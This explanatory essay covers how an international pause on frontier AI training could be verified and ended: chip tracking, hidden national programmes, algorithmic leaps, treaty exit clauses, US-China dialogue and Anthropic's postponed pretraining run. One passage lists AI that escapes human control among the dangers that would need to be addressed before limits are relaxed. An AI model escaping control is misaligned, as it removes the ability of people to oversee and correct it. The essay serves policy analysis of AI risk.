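To verify a halt, inspectors would have to confirm that known data centres were doing only what their owners declared, and that nobody was hiding a large number of chips elsewhere. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Only a few factories can make advanced chips, which would help inspectors.

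Scher and colleagues would use this advantage to track every new chip from the factory. Intelligence agencies and police would track existing chips by combining sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips to check whether their owners were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of this checking. A chip could also report its location, but someone who extracted its secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else.

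The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team also calculated that a country hiding the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. However, *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain quite uncertain.

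The decade and Gan's 12 months measure different things. Gan estimates how long a follower would take to reach a frontier that has stopped moving. In his model the follower gets most of the way by copying, so it can catch up in 12 months even though its own research is only as productive as 1.7% of the leader's compute would make it. The AI Futures Project's decade is the time a hidden programme would need to go far beyond that frontier.

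The comparison shows that counting chips isn't enough if methods leak. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which ideas spread gives a halted leader 14.9 months instead of 12. But Plan A would make research transparent so that each side could check the other, which could give a side that cheats more to copy. Arms control has long had the same problem, since the openness that reassures a rival can also help it.

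Better algorithms would gradually undermine the system, because inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters. Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery during a halt could make a permitted cluster dangerous with little warning. A different approach to AI might need very few specialised chips.

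This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training. They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Developers would have to use approved methods for medium-sized training runs, so an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. These checks might catch a large project, but a few researchers working out an idea on paper would leave almost nothing to inspect. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary home computers if these eventually became powerful enough to train dangerous models, and they think it would be wrong to try.

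Shutting down the chips and the factories that make them would be a more drastic solution. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild enough infrastructure to cheat, and the growth in compute that shortens Gan's agreement would stop. They prefer to keep the chips so that people can keep using existing AI. Supporters of a halt therefore have to choose between keeping today's services and having much more time to respond to a violation.

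Inspection also can't stop a country that breaks the agreement openly. The draft treaty provides for sanctions and, if those fail, other ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. An agreement between only the United States and China wouldn't be enough, because Scher and colleagues expect developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### How an agreement should end

Governments are more likely to sign an agreement if they know how they can leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of them sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly explain what happens when a country wants to leave early.

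An AI agreement needs a better way to decide when the halt ends, because most people who want a halt also want AI development to resume once it is safe. The conditions that are easiest to check are the least informative about safety. Anyone can tell when a fixed period is over, but the date may have nothing to do with the danger, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. Progress in safety research is a more accurate condition, but governments could argue about whether there had been enough. A period without accidents would be weak evidence of safety, since more powerful models might behave differently, and someone who wanted to prolong the halt could deliberately cause an accident.

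Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes control. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Requiring agreement would let countries block conditions they considered reckless, but it would also let a country that wanted to race refuse every proposal until the five years were over. Scher and colleagues would instead keep the restrictions until the danger had passed, which would favour whoever was hardest to convince that it had.

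A country could also withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that starts building a data centre large enough to train frontier models. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so members would have time to leave before the data centre was ready. However, withdrawal clauses can lead to lasting disputes. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other governments still disagree about whether it legally left.

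Four months would be too long for other countries to wait after a member is caught cheating. In Gan's example, if the other country had to wait two months to resume development, the agreement would end at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. By the same reasoning, with a four-month wait it would work for only about the first four months. A treaty should therefore let countries respond to proven cheating immediately and require notice only for other withdrawals.

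### What rivals have done so far

The United States and China have started to talk, but they are far from such a treaty. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. In its own statement, China called the dialogue an AI dialogue. Neither measure limits what companies may train. The incident channel could still be useful, because a government that learns quickly about an accident is less likely to mistake it for an attack.

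Finke estimates the American lead at around seven months, which roughly agrees with estimates from Amodei and from Scher and colleagues. Chinese companies might need longer than that to catch up after an American halt if copying is as important as Gan assumes, because the last part of the gap would then take longest to close. But Gan inferred the importance of copying from his model and did not measure it, and Axios reports that freely downloadable Chinese models are closing the gap.

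Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run is the closest thing to a current test of how rivals respond when one company waits. OpenAI had already paused some of its training in September, so it wasn't following Anthropic's example. Google's four autumn releases show that competition continued, but they aren't evidence that Google took advantage of the delay, because they came before Anthropic announced it and a company usually begins work on a model long before releasing it.

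A rival that did take advantage of the delay would have little reason to say so. It could start a larger training run in December and reveal nothing until it released the model months later. Six weeks is also only about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China, so Chinese companies would probably remain behind even if they worked as fast as they could. The delay could matter more among American companies, whose leads are shorter.

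The delay shows that a leading company can postpone an expensive stage of its work without waiting for its competitors to do the same. It can't show whether the companies would keep an agreement, because they haven't made one. January will be a somewhat better test, since Anthropic has promised to wait longer if its safety work isn't ready. A further delay would hurt the company more, especially if a competitor was about to release a better model.
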